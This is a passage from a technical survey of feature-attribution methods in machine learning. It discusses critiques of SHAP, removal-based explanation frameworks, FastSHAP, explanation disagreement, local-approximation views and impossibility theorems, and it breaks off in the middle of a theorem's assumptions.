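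Their example about acting on an explanation is more damaging. Let $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and a person with $x=1$ has an output of 2, so the single feature gets a score of 2. The person might see this large positive score for an above-average value and try to increase $x$ further, but that would lower the output. Chen and colleagues' loan experiment avoided this problem only because its model was linear.

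Kumar and colleagues add that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, but SHAP compares an output with the average output, which may not correspond to any possible case. Choosing a specific baseline resolves this objection but not the problems found in studies of users. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's results but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

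### Relevant features with a score of zero

From 2023, Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues developed a different criticism, based on logic. They call a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and fixing any smaller subset of them does not. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that misleading rankings occur for yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many variables.

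Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, reduced the problem to a tree with two yes-or-no features. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. If $x_1=0$, the output is $-1/2$ for $x_2=0$ and $3/2$ for $x_2=1$. The four combinations are equally common, so the average output is $3/4$, and conditional and marginal removal give the same result. At $(1,1)$, fixing $x_1=1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not.

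If $x_1$ joins first, it raises the expected output from ¾ to 1. If $x_2$ joins first, it raises the expected output to $5/4$, and $x_1$ then lowers it to 1. The two effects of $x_1$ cancel, so its score is 0, and $x_2$ gets ¼. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva give similar examples for continuous models in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) and call for reassessing the main conclusions researchers have drawn with SHAP.

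The arithmetic is correct, but whether the scores are wrong depends on the question they are meant to answer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already argued that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets of features are two equally valid standards for an explanation. The Shapley values here correctly divide the difference between 1 and the average of ¾, but they do not identify which feature guarantees the output. The criticism still applies to anyone who reads a score of zero as "no influence", as many users presumably do.

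Létoffé and colleagues kept the Shapley formula but replaced the value function with one that sets $v(S)=1$ if fixing $S$ guarantees the prediction and $v(S)=0$ otherwise. For the tree, this gives scores of $(1,0)$. They proved that under this definition a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), the group attributes the flaws solely to the value function.

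Computing the corrected scores exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist, even for some restricted circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) similarly finds that scores built from abductive explanations are sound in theory but intractable for almost any interesting class of classifiers. Létoffé and colleagues propose a version that takes less computation, which runs SHAP on whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases. Their version never did, though it isn't guaranteed to avoid this error.

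Their newer tool, nuSHAP, approximates the corrected scores. It can check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction across a sample of cases instead of all possible inputs. The 2026 paper compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's, using a measure that gives more weight to the top features and equals 1 when the rankings match perfectly. The average ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises to 0 for a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. This shows that the two tools measure different things, but it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong.

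Sparse data can also affect the corrected scores. If the sample is the training data and no other case shares any feature value with the case being explained, each feature alone guarantees the prediction within that sample, so all features get equal scores, as they did under conditional removal.

### Still two standards in 2026

Two papers from February 2026 differ on which version of the Shapley value is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that marginal removal has become dominant in recent research and that the most popular software uses it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and sets the marginal one aside. In July, Sarpong and Commey still listed the ambiguity of the value function among the main sources of disagreement about Shapley explanations.

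The mathematical questions are mostly settled. Researchers agree that conditional Shapley values can credit features the model doesn't use, and that marginal Shapley values depend on impossible inputs. They still disagree about which fault matters more, and they can't resolve that for every use with a theorem.

### Did the framework hide the choice or reveal it?

SHAP's uniqueness theorem arguably made it easy to overlook a modelling choice, the value function, though the 2017 paper did not quite hide it. The paper states the theorem's condition and labels the independence assumption at the step that relies on it. But Lundberg and Lee also called SHAP values "a unified measure of feature importance that various methods approximate", which made differences in the value function look like errors in estimating one quantity. As a result, other researchers worked on better estimates of the conditional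 expectation without first asking whether it was the right target.

The opposite reading is that the common notation made the choice visible. Once every method is written as the Shapley formula applied to some $v$, researchers can compare the value functions and prove things about them. Within about two years, Sundararajan and Najmi had identified the axioms that fail for $f$, and Janzing and colleagues had shown that the supposed approximation answers a causal question. Janzing and colleagues also noted that SHAP's tree explainer had changed to match their view. Létoffé and colleagues could later repair what they saw as a flaw by replacing one function. But SHAP deserves only part of the credit. Janzing and colleagues acknowledged that their ideas were already present, at least implicitly, in 2016 work by Datta and colleagues, and the distinction between $v$ and the formula is as old as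 the Shapley value.

The second reading fits the research better, and the first fits how Lundberg and Lee promoted their method. Their framework helped to expose an error, which counts as progress, although the error was in SHAP, their own method. The uniqueness theorem gave people a reason to use SHAP before anyone had settled which version they should use.

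## 2020–2022: Twenty-six methods described as feature removal

Both sides of the dispute over SHAP kept the Shapley formula but disagreed about how to remove a feature. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) treated removal as one of three choices and let all three vary. They identified 26 existing methods that measure a feature's influence by removing features from the model, and named this class removal-based explanations.

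### Three choices

The first choice is how to define the model's output when only the features in a set $S$ are known, written $F(x_S)$. The second is which behaviour of the model to examine, such as the output itself, the error on one labelled case or the average error over a whole dataset. Together, these choices define the value function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every set. Errors count as negative, so that useful features raise $v$. The third choice is how to summarise the $2^d$ values for $d$ features, either as one score per feature or as a short list of important features.

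| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| LIME for images | Grey out patches | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
| Kernel SHAP | Average over the data (marginal) | One prediction | Shapley values |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blur | One prediction | Small region whose removal lowers the output most |
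| Permutation test | Average over the data (marginal) | Error over the dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |

The permutation test comes from outside feature attribution; Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests. It shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises, so its scores describe the model as a whole rather than any single output. In the table, though, it has the same removal rule as Kernel SHAP and the same summary as occlusion.

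The choice of summary alone can change the size and even the sign of a feature's score. In the sickness score example from the SHAP paper, $v$ is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either symptom and 2 with both. A symptom scores −3 if we measure the effect of removing it from the pair, and 5 if we measure the effect of adding it to no symptoms. Its Shapley value is 1. RISE, an image method that averages $v$ over random sets containing the feature, would give 3.5.

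Covert and colleagues showed that LIME's regression, without its complexity penalty, can reproduce several of these summaries. If only the full set and the sets missing one feature have weight, each slope is the effect of removing that feature alone. If only the empty set and the single-feature sets have weight, each slope is the effect of adding that feature alone. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, a rule from the study of voting power that averages a feature's contributions over all sets of the other features. This is why ordinary regression earlier gave each feature of $x_1x_2x_3$ a slope of ¼. Adding a feature changes the product for only one of the four sets it can join.

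Hammer and Holzman had proved the Banzhaf result in 1992. Covert and colleagues wrote that explanation research had often "either reinvented or borrowed" ideas from game theory. They also compared feature removal to Mill's method of difference and to psychological research on how people imagine events turning out differently. Users can at least learn from the game theory which properties a summary has. The psychological research gives a plausible reason for averaging over alternatives, but Covert and colleagues did not test it on anyone.

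The framework lists 14 removal rules, six behaviours and eight summaries, which make 672 combinations, though some overlap. It excludes integrated gradients, which uses derivatives and never removes a set of features. Choosing a rule, a behaviour and a summary doesn't always determine the explanation. L2X and REAL-X, two methods that select important features, share all three but give different results because they train their models differently.

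Writing the methods in one form exposed some flaws. Covert and colleagues required that $F(x_S)$ not depend on the values of the missing features, and two of the removal rules fail this requirement. Blurring leaves large objects, such as mountains, recognisable. LIME for tables replaces a category with a random different one, so removing a "yes" from a yes-or-no feature always inserts a "no".

### Probability and information

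The paper's main theoretical claim is that conditional removal is the only removal rule consistent with both the laws of probability and the data. In this argument, $F(x_S)$ is an estimate of the outcome's probability (or its average, for a numerical outcome) given only $x_S$, and such estimates must be consistent with one another.

Suppose two medical tests always agree, each is positive half the time, and a model gives the probability of a disease as $x_1x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. When neither result is known, marginal removal averages the model's output over real patients and gives ½. When only the first result is known, marginal removal still draws the second from all patients, so it gives ½ if the first is positive and 0 if it is negative. These two cases are equally common, so their average should equal the original ½, but it is ¼. Conditional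 removal draws the second result only from patients with the same first result, so it gives 1 and 0, which average to ½.

Covert and colleagues proved that, for any distribution $q$ over the features, exactly one removal rule that keeps the model's full predictions is consistent with it:

$$F(x_S)=\mathbb E_{q(X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S)}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

If $q$ is the real distribution of the data, this is conditional removal. Other rules are consistent with other distributions. Setting missing features to zero, for example, is consistent with one in which every feature is always zero. The theorem does not refute Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal removal, because they interpret $F(x_S)$ as the result of setting inputs by hand rather than as a probability given partial knowledge.

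The link to information theory needs a further assumption, which Covert and colleagues call optimistic: that the model is optimal and outputs the true probability $p(y\mid x)$. If the behaviour is the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, then

$$v(S)=\log p(y\mid x_S)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x_S)}{p(y)}+\log p(y).$$

The logarithm of the fraction measures how much information $x_S$ carries about the outcome $y$, and the last term is the same for every $S$. The average of the first term over the dataset is the mutual information between the known features and the outcome. In the medical example, each test alone carries one bit about the disease, and the two together also carry one bit. The Shapley value gives each test half a bit. Removing one test at a time gives both a score of zero, because the other test still carries the full bit.

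A drawback of this interpretation is that the formula contains no $f$, so if the model is optimal, the explanation describes the data rather than how the model reaches its answer. If the model is not optimal, the link is only approximate. One version avoids assuming optimality by comparing $F(x_S)$ with the model's own full output instead of the true outcome, so the scores measure information about that output. Like Chen and colleagues, Covert and colleagues accept that the best removal rule depends on the question.

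### Learning to predict with features missing

Computing conditional removal exactly requires knowing how every set of features depends on every other. A surrogate model avoids this. It is a second model that receives inputs with some features masked and learns to match the original model's output on the complete input. Training minimises the average loss between the surrogate's output $F(x_S)$ and the original model's output $f(x)$ over random cases and random sets of features. Under squared error, the best prediction from $x_S$ alone is the average of $f(X)$ over all cases that share those values, which is the conditional expectation. Covert and colleagues proved the same for cross-entropy.

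In the earlier example, where $f=x_1$ and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, a surrogate given only $x_2=2$ learns to output 2. It doesn't need to generate a plausible $x_1$. Each set of features takes one run of the surrogate, whereas marginal removal averages over many runs of the original model.

The feature sets used to train a surrogate must be chosen independently of the inputs. L2X trains its surrogate together with the part that selects features, so the choice of features can itself reveal the answer, whatever their values. REAL-X fixed this by first training the surrogate on random sets. Frye and colleagues had separately proposed surrogates for Shapley values, with a proof for squared error. Covert and colleagues showed how this existing technique fitted among the alternatives and that it could replace other removal rules without changing the rest of a method.

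### Eighty combinations

Covert and colleagues then tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new. They used five summaries: removing one feature at a time, adding one feature at a time, RISE's average, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. They removed features by using default values, a surrogate, or averages over uniform distributions, over each feature's own distribution, or over whole cases from the data.

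Their census dataset has only 12 features, so they could add another removal rule by training a separate model for every set of features. This was the closest available approximation to conditional removal. They used all 30 combinations to explain a tree model's predictions of whether each of 256 people earned more than $50,000.

The surrogate's explanations were closest on average to those from the separate models, as the theory implied, but the surrogate occasionally made large errors. Default values and uniform sampling gave very different explanations from the rest. Averaging over whole cases and averaging over each feature separately gave nearly identical results on this dataset.

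They used 25 combinations to explain a neural network's loss on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The gap at the top of a 4 helps to distinguish it from a 9. Replacing removed pixels with zeros gives the blank pixels in that gap no credit, because they are already zero. The surrogate with Shapley values did highlight the gap. But the surrogate worked badly when they removed one pixel at a time, because neighbouring pixels reveal almost everything about the missing one, and the remaining scores were mostly noise.

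The third dataset contained 510 breast cancer patients and 100 randomly selected genes. Covert and colleagues used another 25 combinations to rank the genes by how much information they carried about the tumour's subtype. They then trained new models on the top gene, the top two, and so on up to 20. The genes chosen by the surrogate with Shapley values gave the best results overall.

### The explanation that matches the test

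Many researchers compare attribution methods with a deletion test. They rank an image's pixels by attribution score, remove the highest-ranked first and measure how quickly the model's performance falls. The test itself needs a rule for removing pixels, so Covert and colleagues expected it to favour explanations that remove features in the same way.

They checked this on 100 MNIST digits with three versions of the test. One replaced deleted pixels with zeros, one used the surrogate, and one used a new classifier trained on images with missing pixels. These are the scores for explanations that use Shapley values, where higher is better:

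| Removal in the explanation | Test with zeros | Test with surrogate | Test with new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default values (zeros) | 10.286 | 0.466 | 0.690 |
| Uniform sampling | 5.003 | 0.720 | 0.833 |
| Each feature sampled separately | 5.611 | 0.888 | 1.060 |
| Whole cases sampled (marginal) | 6.797 | 1.451 | 1.781 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 | 3.151 | 3.728 |

Default values rank first in the test with zeros and last in the test with the surrogate, and the surrogate explanation does the reverse. Both tests use the same explanations and images. An insertion test, which removes the least important pixels first, shows the same reversal between these two explanations. Lower scores are better in the insertion test. With zeros, default values score 0.134 and the surrogate explanation scores 0.347, but with the surrogate, they score 0.100 and 0.014 respectively.

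The match between the explanation's removal method and the test's also matters for other summaries, but the matched method doesn't always score best. In the deletion test with zeros, default values were best for all five summaries. With the surrogate as the mask, surrogate explanations were best for three of the five. When Covert and colleagues removed one pixel at a time, the surrogate scored only 0.426, against 0.875 for marginal removal, probably because of the noise they had already seen in those explanations.

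Testing with the new classifier gives the surrogate some advantage, because both learn to make the best prediction from whatever pixels remain, and so both approximate conditional removal. Shapley values have a similar advantage, because they average over sets of every size and a deletion test passes through sets of every size. These advantages help explain why the surrogate with Shapley values did so well. Covert and colleagues acknowledged both, and added that the new classifier measures how informative the pixels are, not how faithful the explanation is to the original model.

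Given these results, a high rank on earlier tests such as Sensitivity-$n$ and ROAR may show only that the explanation and the test remove features in the same way. Sensitivity-$n$ sets features to zero, which favors occlusion and other methods that do the same. ROAR trains a new model, which favors methods that allow for retraining. The evidence is stronger when a method wins under several different removal rules, as Shapley values did among the five summaries in all three deletion tests.

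This prediction was confirmed, though only on one dataset. It followed directly from the framework, because one has to separate removal from the rest of a method to see that the test also involves a choice of how to remove features. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee had already discussed the importance of baselines for gradient methods in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). Covert and colleagues added a way to tell in advance which explanation a test would favour.

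Later research found the same kind of instability. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that different evaluation strategies produce conflicting rankings of methods. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) also starts from the fact that explanations and their tests both remove features. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) shows that someone can deliberately change an evaluation's outcome by choosing innocent-looking settings, and proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

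### FastSHAP and vision transformers

The surrogate made each $v(S)$ quick to compute, but calculating Shapley values still meant evaluating many feature sets for every explanation. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan, Covert and colleagues, 2021) trained a neural network to output them directly.

Training does not require any known Shapley values. At each step, the program draws an input $x$, a class and a random set $S$. The network proposes scores $\phi_i(x)$, and the program adjusts it to reduce

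$$\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2.$$

If the sets follow the Shapley kernel and the scores satisfy completeness, the network that minimises this error on average outputs exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP solves the same regression from scratch for each input, whereas this network learns to solve it for all inputs.

On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model runs per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. FastSHAP explained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 0.04 minutes, while Kernel SHAP took about 454. But training FastSHAP took another 694 minutes, so it saves time only for more than about 1,500 explanations. On Imagenette, a set of larger images, the threshold is about 135.

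FastSHAP works with any removal rule, and Jethani and colleagues tested it with surrogate, marginal and baseline removal. They also ran Kernel SHAP on images twice, once with zeros and once with a surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate raised average accuracy from 0.78 to 0.86 when the model was given only the top-ranked pixels. This comparison changes only the removal rule, as recommended in the framework. But the scoring model had been trained on masked images in almost the same way as the surrogate, so the test again favoured the surrogate-based explanation.

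Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, applied the approach to transformers that process an image as 196 patches. Transformers can ignore a patch if one sets the attention it receives to zero. This alone worked poorly once many patches were missing, so they also fine-tuned the classifier on randomly masked images, which made it a surrogate. They then trained an explainer with FastSHAP's loss and proved that

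$$\text{average error}\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the explainer's loss, $\mathcal L^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would give, and $H_{d-1}=1+½+\dots+1/(d-1)$. With 196 patches the error is at most about 3.4 times the square root of the excess loss. In practice, the explainer was as accurate as Kernel SHAP with roughly 120,000 model runs.

In a deletion test on Imagenette, where lower scores are better, Covert, Kim and Lee's method scored 0.691, against 0.779 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.951 for a random ranking. But the fine-tuned classifier that the method explained was also used to score it, and they conceded that removal-based methods are "implicitly related" to such tests. The method also did best with a separately trained evaluator. When they retrained on the masked images, as ROAR does, several older methods beat it.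 They attributed this to the shape of the deleted area, which can reveal the object. When they retrained without information about the patches' positions, their method did best for small deletions.

Both methods draw on the framework, but it was not their main source. Their papers cite *Explaining by Removing* for the proof that an ideal surrogate gives conditional removal. The surrogate came from Frye and colleagues and from REAL-X, and the loss came from Kernel SHAP and the 1988 regression that it builds on. *Explaining by Removing* speculates that more methods would learn to produce explanations in real time, but its published version already cites FastSHAP as an example.

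The framework has most clearly influenced how researchers now group methods. In 2023, Lin, Covert and Lee, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied how sensitive removal-based methods as a group are to changes in the input and the model. Earlier researchers had studied this mainly for gradient methods.

### Filling the empty cells

An earlier version of the paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), arranges the methods in a grid and states that every empty position "represents a viable new explanation method". It also acknowledges that the connections between methods may raise questions about how novel some recent ones are.

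Calling the 68 new combinations in the removal grid 68 discoveries would overstate their importance, because the grid doesn't predict how well they would work. For example, anyone can combine uniform sampling with Banzhaf values, but the grid gives no reason to expect good explanations from the result. Mendeleev's periodic table also had gaps, but he predicted the properties of the missing elements, and chemists later found several of them.

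The best combinations were also not very new. Covert and colleagues wrote that the best one on MNIST roughly corresponds to LossSHAP, a version of SHAP that explains a model's loss, and the best one on the cancer data to SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee had already published. Both methods were originally defined with conditional removal, and the surrogate made this practical. FastSHAP and the vision transformer method likewise combine a surrogate with Shapley values for one prediction, which Covert and colleagues counted as a version of SHAP in the census experiment. Neither method uses one of the 68 combinations. Others may use some of those combinations without naming them, but they have not become well-known methods.

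One later method, SHAP-KL, did fill an empty cell. Introduced in *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023), it uses a surrogate and Shapley values but scores a set of features by how closely the prediction from those features matches the full prediction across all classes. L2X and REAL-X had examined the same behaviour, but only to select features. The 80 combinations did not include this combination.

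SHAP-KL was designed to address a known fault in existing methods, which is that an explanation for one class can hide the evidence against it. If a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain" and the explanation leaves out "denies", readmission looks more likely than the whole note suggests. In tests on three kinds of clinical data, methods that consider all classes did better on average for heart recordings and retinal images, but slightly worse for text. The grid could have shown that this combination was available, but the motive for building it came from the fault in existing methods.

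Filling the cells was more useful as an experiment, because it let Covert and colleagues change one choice while holding the others fixed. They learned that removing one pixel at a time works badly with a good surrogate, and that a test's removal rule can reverse a ranking. They could not have learned either by comparing the 26 published methods, which often differ in several choices at once.

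## 2021–2026: General theories of attribution and the limits they proved

By 2021, data scientists had dozens of methods for explaining the same prediction. Researchers had shown how many of the methods were related to each other, but users still had little guidance on which to choose.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explained models at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered methods to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought the scores were not comparable, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns Shapley values.

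Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and used them to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

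On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. Even a linear model can produce this pattern. For $f=x_1+3x_2$ at $(10,1)$ with a zero baseline, the gradient is $(1,3)$ and Gradient × Input is $(10,3)$. The gradient correctly ranks $x_2$ first by the effect of a one-unit change, while Gradient × Input correctly ranks $x_1$ first by its contribution to the output of 13.

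In a second study, 25 academics and industry practitioners compared pairs of explanations of the reoffending model. When they thought a pair disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons were about the method's theory, its stability or how recent the paper was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. The paper also reports that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules for resolving disagreements or showed no idea how to resolve them, but that is 12 of just 14 people. The study is better evidence that methods disagree than of how practitioners handle the disagreements. It does suggest that a method's theoretical reputation affects whether people trust it.

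*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanations from different methods agree, which lets developers control how much they disagree. This changes the model without settling which method was right. Many methods already agree on linear models, so training could produce agreement just by making the model more nearly linear.

### Eight methods as local approximations

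Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offered a reason for the disagreement. Han and Lakkaraju had both worked on the earlier study. They argued that eight popular methods all approximate the model $f$ near an input $x_0$ with a simpler model $g$, and differ in what they count as near and how they measure the error:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

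Here $\mathcal G$ is a class of simple models, in practice linear ones. The random variable $\xi$ perturbs the input, its distribution $\mathcal Z$ defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ is the loss. The average of a valid loss is zero only if $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the neighbourhood, although one of the losses below ignores a constant difference between them.

| Method | How it perturbs the input | Loss |
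|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the input by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | Scales the input by a number approaching 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Removes random features, with LIME's weights | Squared error |
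| Kernel SHAP | Removes random features, with the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Singles out one feature at a time | Squared error |

The gradient-matching loss is the squared distance between the gradients of $f$ and $g$. To derive integrated gradients from it, multiply each feature of $x_0$ by its own factor $\xi_i$ and let $g(\xi)=w\cdot\xi$. By the chain rule, the derivative of $f(\xi\odot x_0)$ with respect to $\xi_i$ is $x_{0,i}\,\partial_i f(\xi\odot x_0)$, while the derivative of $g$ is $w_i$. The average loss is therefore

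$$L(w)=\mathbb E\,\big\|x_0\odot\nabla f(\xi\odot x_0)-w\big\|^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero shows that the best $w$ is the average of $x_0\odot\nabla f(\xi\odot x_0)$. If all the factors take the same value $\alpha$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this becomes

$$w_i=x_{0,i}\int_0^1\partial_i f(\alpha x_0)\,d\alpha,$$

which is integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

The factors have to vary separately when we differentiate but take equal values when we draw samples. The paper is inconsistent about this, since its summary table uses one shared number and its appendix uses a vector. If we draw the factors independently, $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ gets the scores $(½,⅓)$, which do not sum to the output of 1, whereas integrated gradients gives $(⅔,⅓)$.

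### How much the approximation view explains

The derivation uses only one fact about optimisation, that the mean minimises the average squared distance to a set of numbers. We could write any method that averages something as the solution to a least-squares problem in the same way. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence for LIME and Kernel SHAP is "mostly by definition", because both already fit a linear model by weighted regression.

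Occlusion fits even more loosely. Its loss compares the drop in output from removing feature $i$ with the weight $w_i$, so each weight has to match only one number and can match it perfectly. We could replace the drops with random numbers and "derive" a random explanation in the same way. Occlusion's loss doesn't satisfy the requirement of a valid loss, which is supposed to prevent this. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the weights $(1,1)$ give zero loss, although $g=x_1+x_2$ outputs 1 at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where $f$ outputs 0.

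The link between C-LIME and SmoothGrad is more informative. C-LIME adds noise to the input and fits a line to the model's outputs, without computing any derivatives, and SmoothGrad averages derivatives. For $f=x^3$ at $x=1$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the slope of C-LIME's line approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb E[(1+\xi)^3\xi]}{\sigma^2}=3+3\sigma^2$$

as the number of samples grows. SmoothGrad averages the derivative $3(1+\xi)^2$, which also gives $3+3\sigma^2$. An identity called Stein's lemma guarantees this agreement for Gaussian noise. It is a true reduction, but Agarwal and colleagues had already proved it in 2021, as Han and colleagues note.

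They also list six methods that do not fit: Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, FullGrad and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT does not fit because its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function, whereas an approximation of $f$ depends only on $f$. This reason is more informative than most of the inclusions because it identifies a property that all members of the class must have. The appendix excludes layer-wise relevance propagation for the same reason, even though the method's basic rule equals Gradient × Input in ReLU networks.

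### A theorem with no free lunch

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_x\ell(f,g,0,x)$$

be the worst error of the simple model that fits $f$ best over all possible inputs. The theorem states that however well an explanation $g^*$ fits in one neighbourhood of $x_0$, there is another neighbourhood where its maximum error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

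The proof uses a neighbourhood defined as the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where $g^*$ has its largest error. That error cannot be smaller than the largest error of the best simple model, which is $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

On the interval from −1 to 1, the straight line that approximates $f(x)=x^2$ with the smallest maximum absolute error is the constant ½, which is wrong by ½ at −1, 0 and 1. The tangent at $x_0=1$, which is $2x-1$, fits well near 1 but is wrong by 4 at −1, so it approximates $f$ poorly over the whole interval.

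The bad neighbourhood in the proof depends on the explanation and may cover the whole input space. The proof never uses the assumption that $g^*$ fits well near $x_0$. The theorem therefore shows only that if no simple model fits $f$ everywhere, any given simple model must fail somewhere. It doesn't show that a good explanation for one neighbourhood must be bad for another fixed in advance. The advice that users should specify a neighbourhood before asking for the best explanation is sensible but doesn't need the theorem.

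### Choosing a method by model recovery

Han and colleagues proposed choosing among methods by a principle called model recovery, which requires the explanation to return $f$ itself if $f$ already belongs to the class of simple models. For a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return $w$, while the other five return $w_ix_i$. They therefore recommend that explanations for continuous data use methods that add noise, or a version of integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the input.

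This principle assumes that an explanation should recover the model, but whether it should is the question behind the disagreement. In the example $x_1+3x_2$ at $(10,1)$, the weights $(1,3)$ recover the model, but only the products $(10,3)$ sum to the output. A user who wants to divide up the output has no reason to regard those products as an error. The paper's argument against explaining continuous models by removing features is stronger. For $\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$, the output is zero whether we keep the feature or set it to zero, so removing it doesn't show how the model behaves between 0 and 1.

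Han and colleagues ran their experiments on World Health Organization life expectancy data (2,938 observations, 20 features) and the HELOC dataset of home equity credit applications (9,871 applications, 24 features). For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, then explained the models' predictions for 100 test cases. They confirmed that standard implementations of seven methods closely matched the corresponding approximations, and that the methods recovered linear models, as the algebra implies.

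The outcome of a third experiment was less certain in advance. It perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. When those features were replaced with zeros, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When Gaussian noise was added instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The result was consistent across datasets and models, and also held for the highest-ranked features. Covert and colleagues had already shown that a test favours explanations that remove features in the same way as the test does. The result extends that finding to noise and is the framework's best confirmed prediction.

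The framework did less to produce new methods. As an example, the paper sketches SparseSmoothGrad, which adds a penalty for each nonzero weight to SmoothGrad's loss, but the three experiments do not include it. The paper says that it has no closed-form solution and needs a special solver. With a linear $g$, however, there is a simple one. If $m_i$ is the SmoothGrad score and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, each weight separately minimises

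$$(m_i-w_i)^2+\lambda\,\mathbf 1[w_i\neq0].$$

SparseSmoothGrad differs from SmoothGrad only in setting small scores to zero. It keeps a score $m_i$ if $m_i^2>\lambda$, so with $\lambda=1$, the scores $(3,0.5)$ become $(3,0)$.

### Scores that cannot predict the effect of a change

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if its input changed, for example whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods, people cannot reliably make such predictions from the scores alone.

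The methods in this class satisfy completeness and a property that the paper calls linearity. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both properties.

A user looks at the scores for an input $x$ and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$. The theorem makes two assumptions:

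1. There is an interval of possible values around this range, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of the interval outside the range.
2. The class of possible models includes every function that follows either hypothesis within the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks can represent such functions when the hypotheses are themselves piecewise linear.

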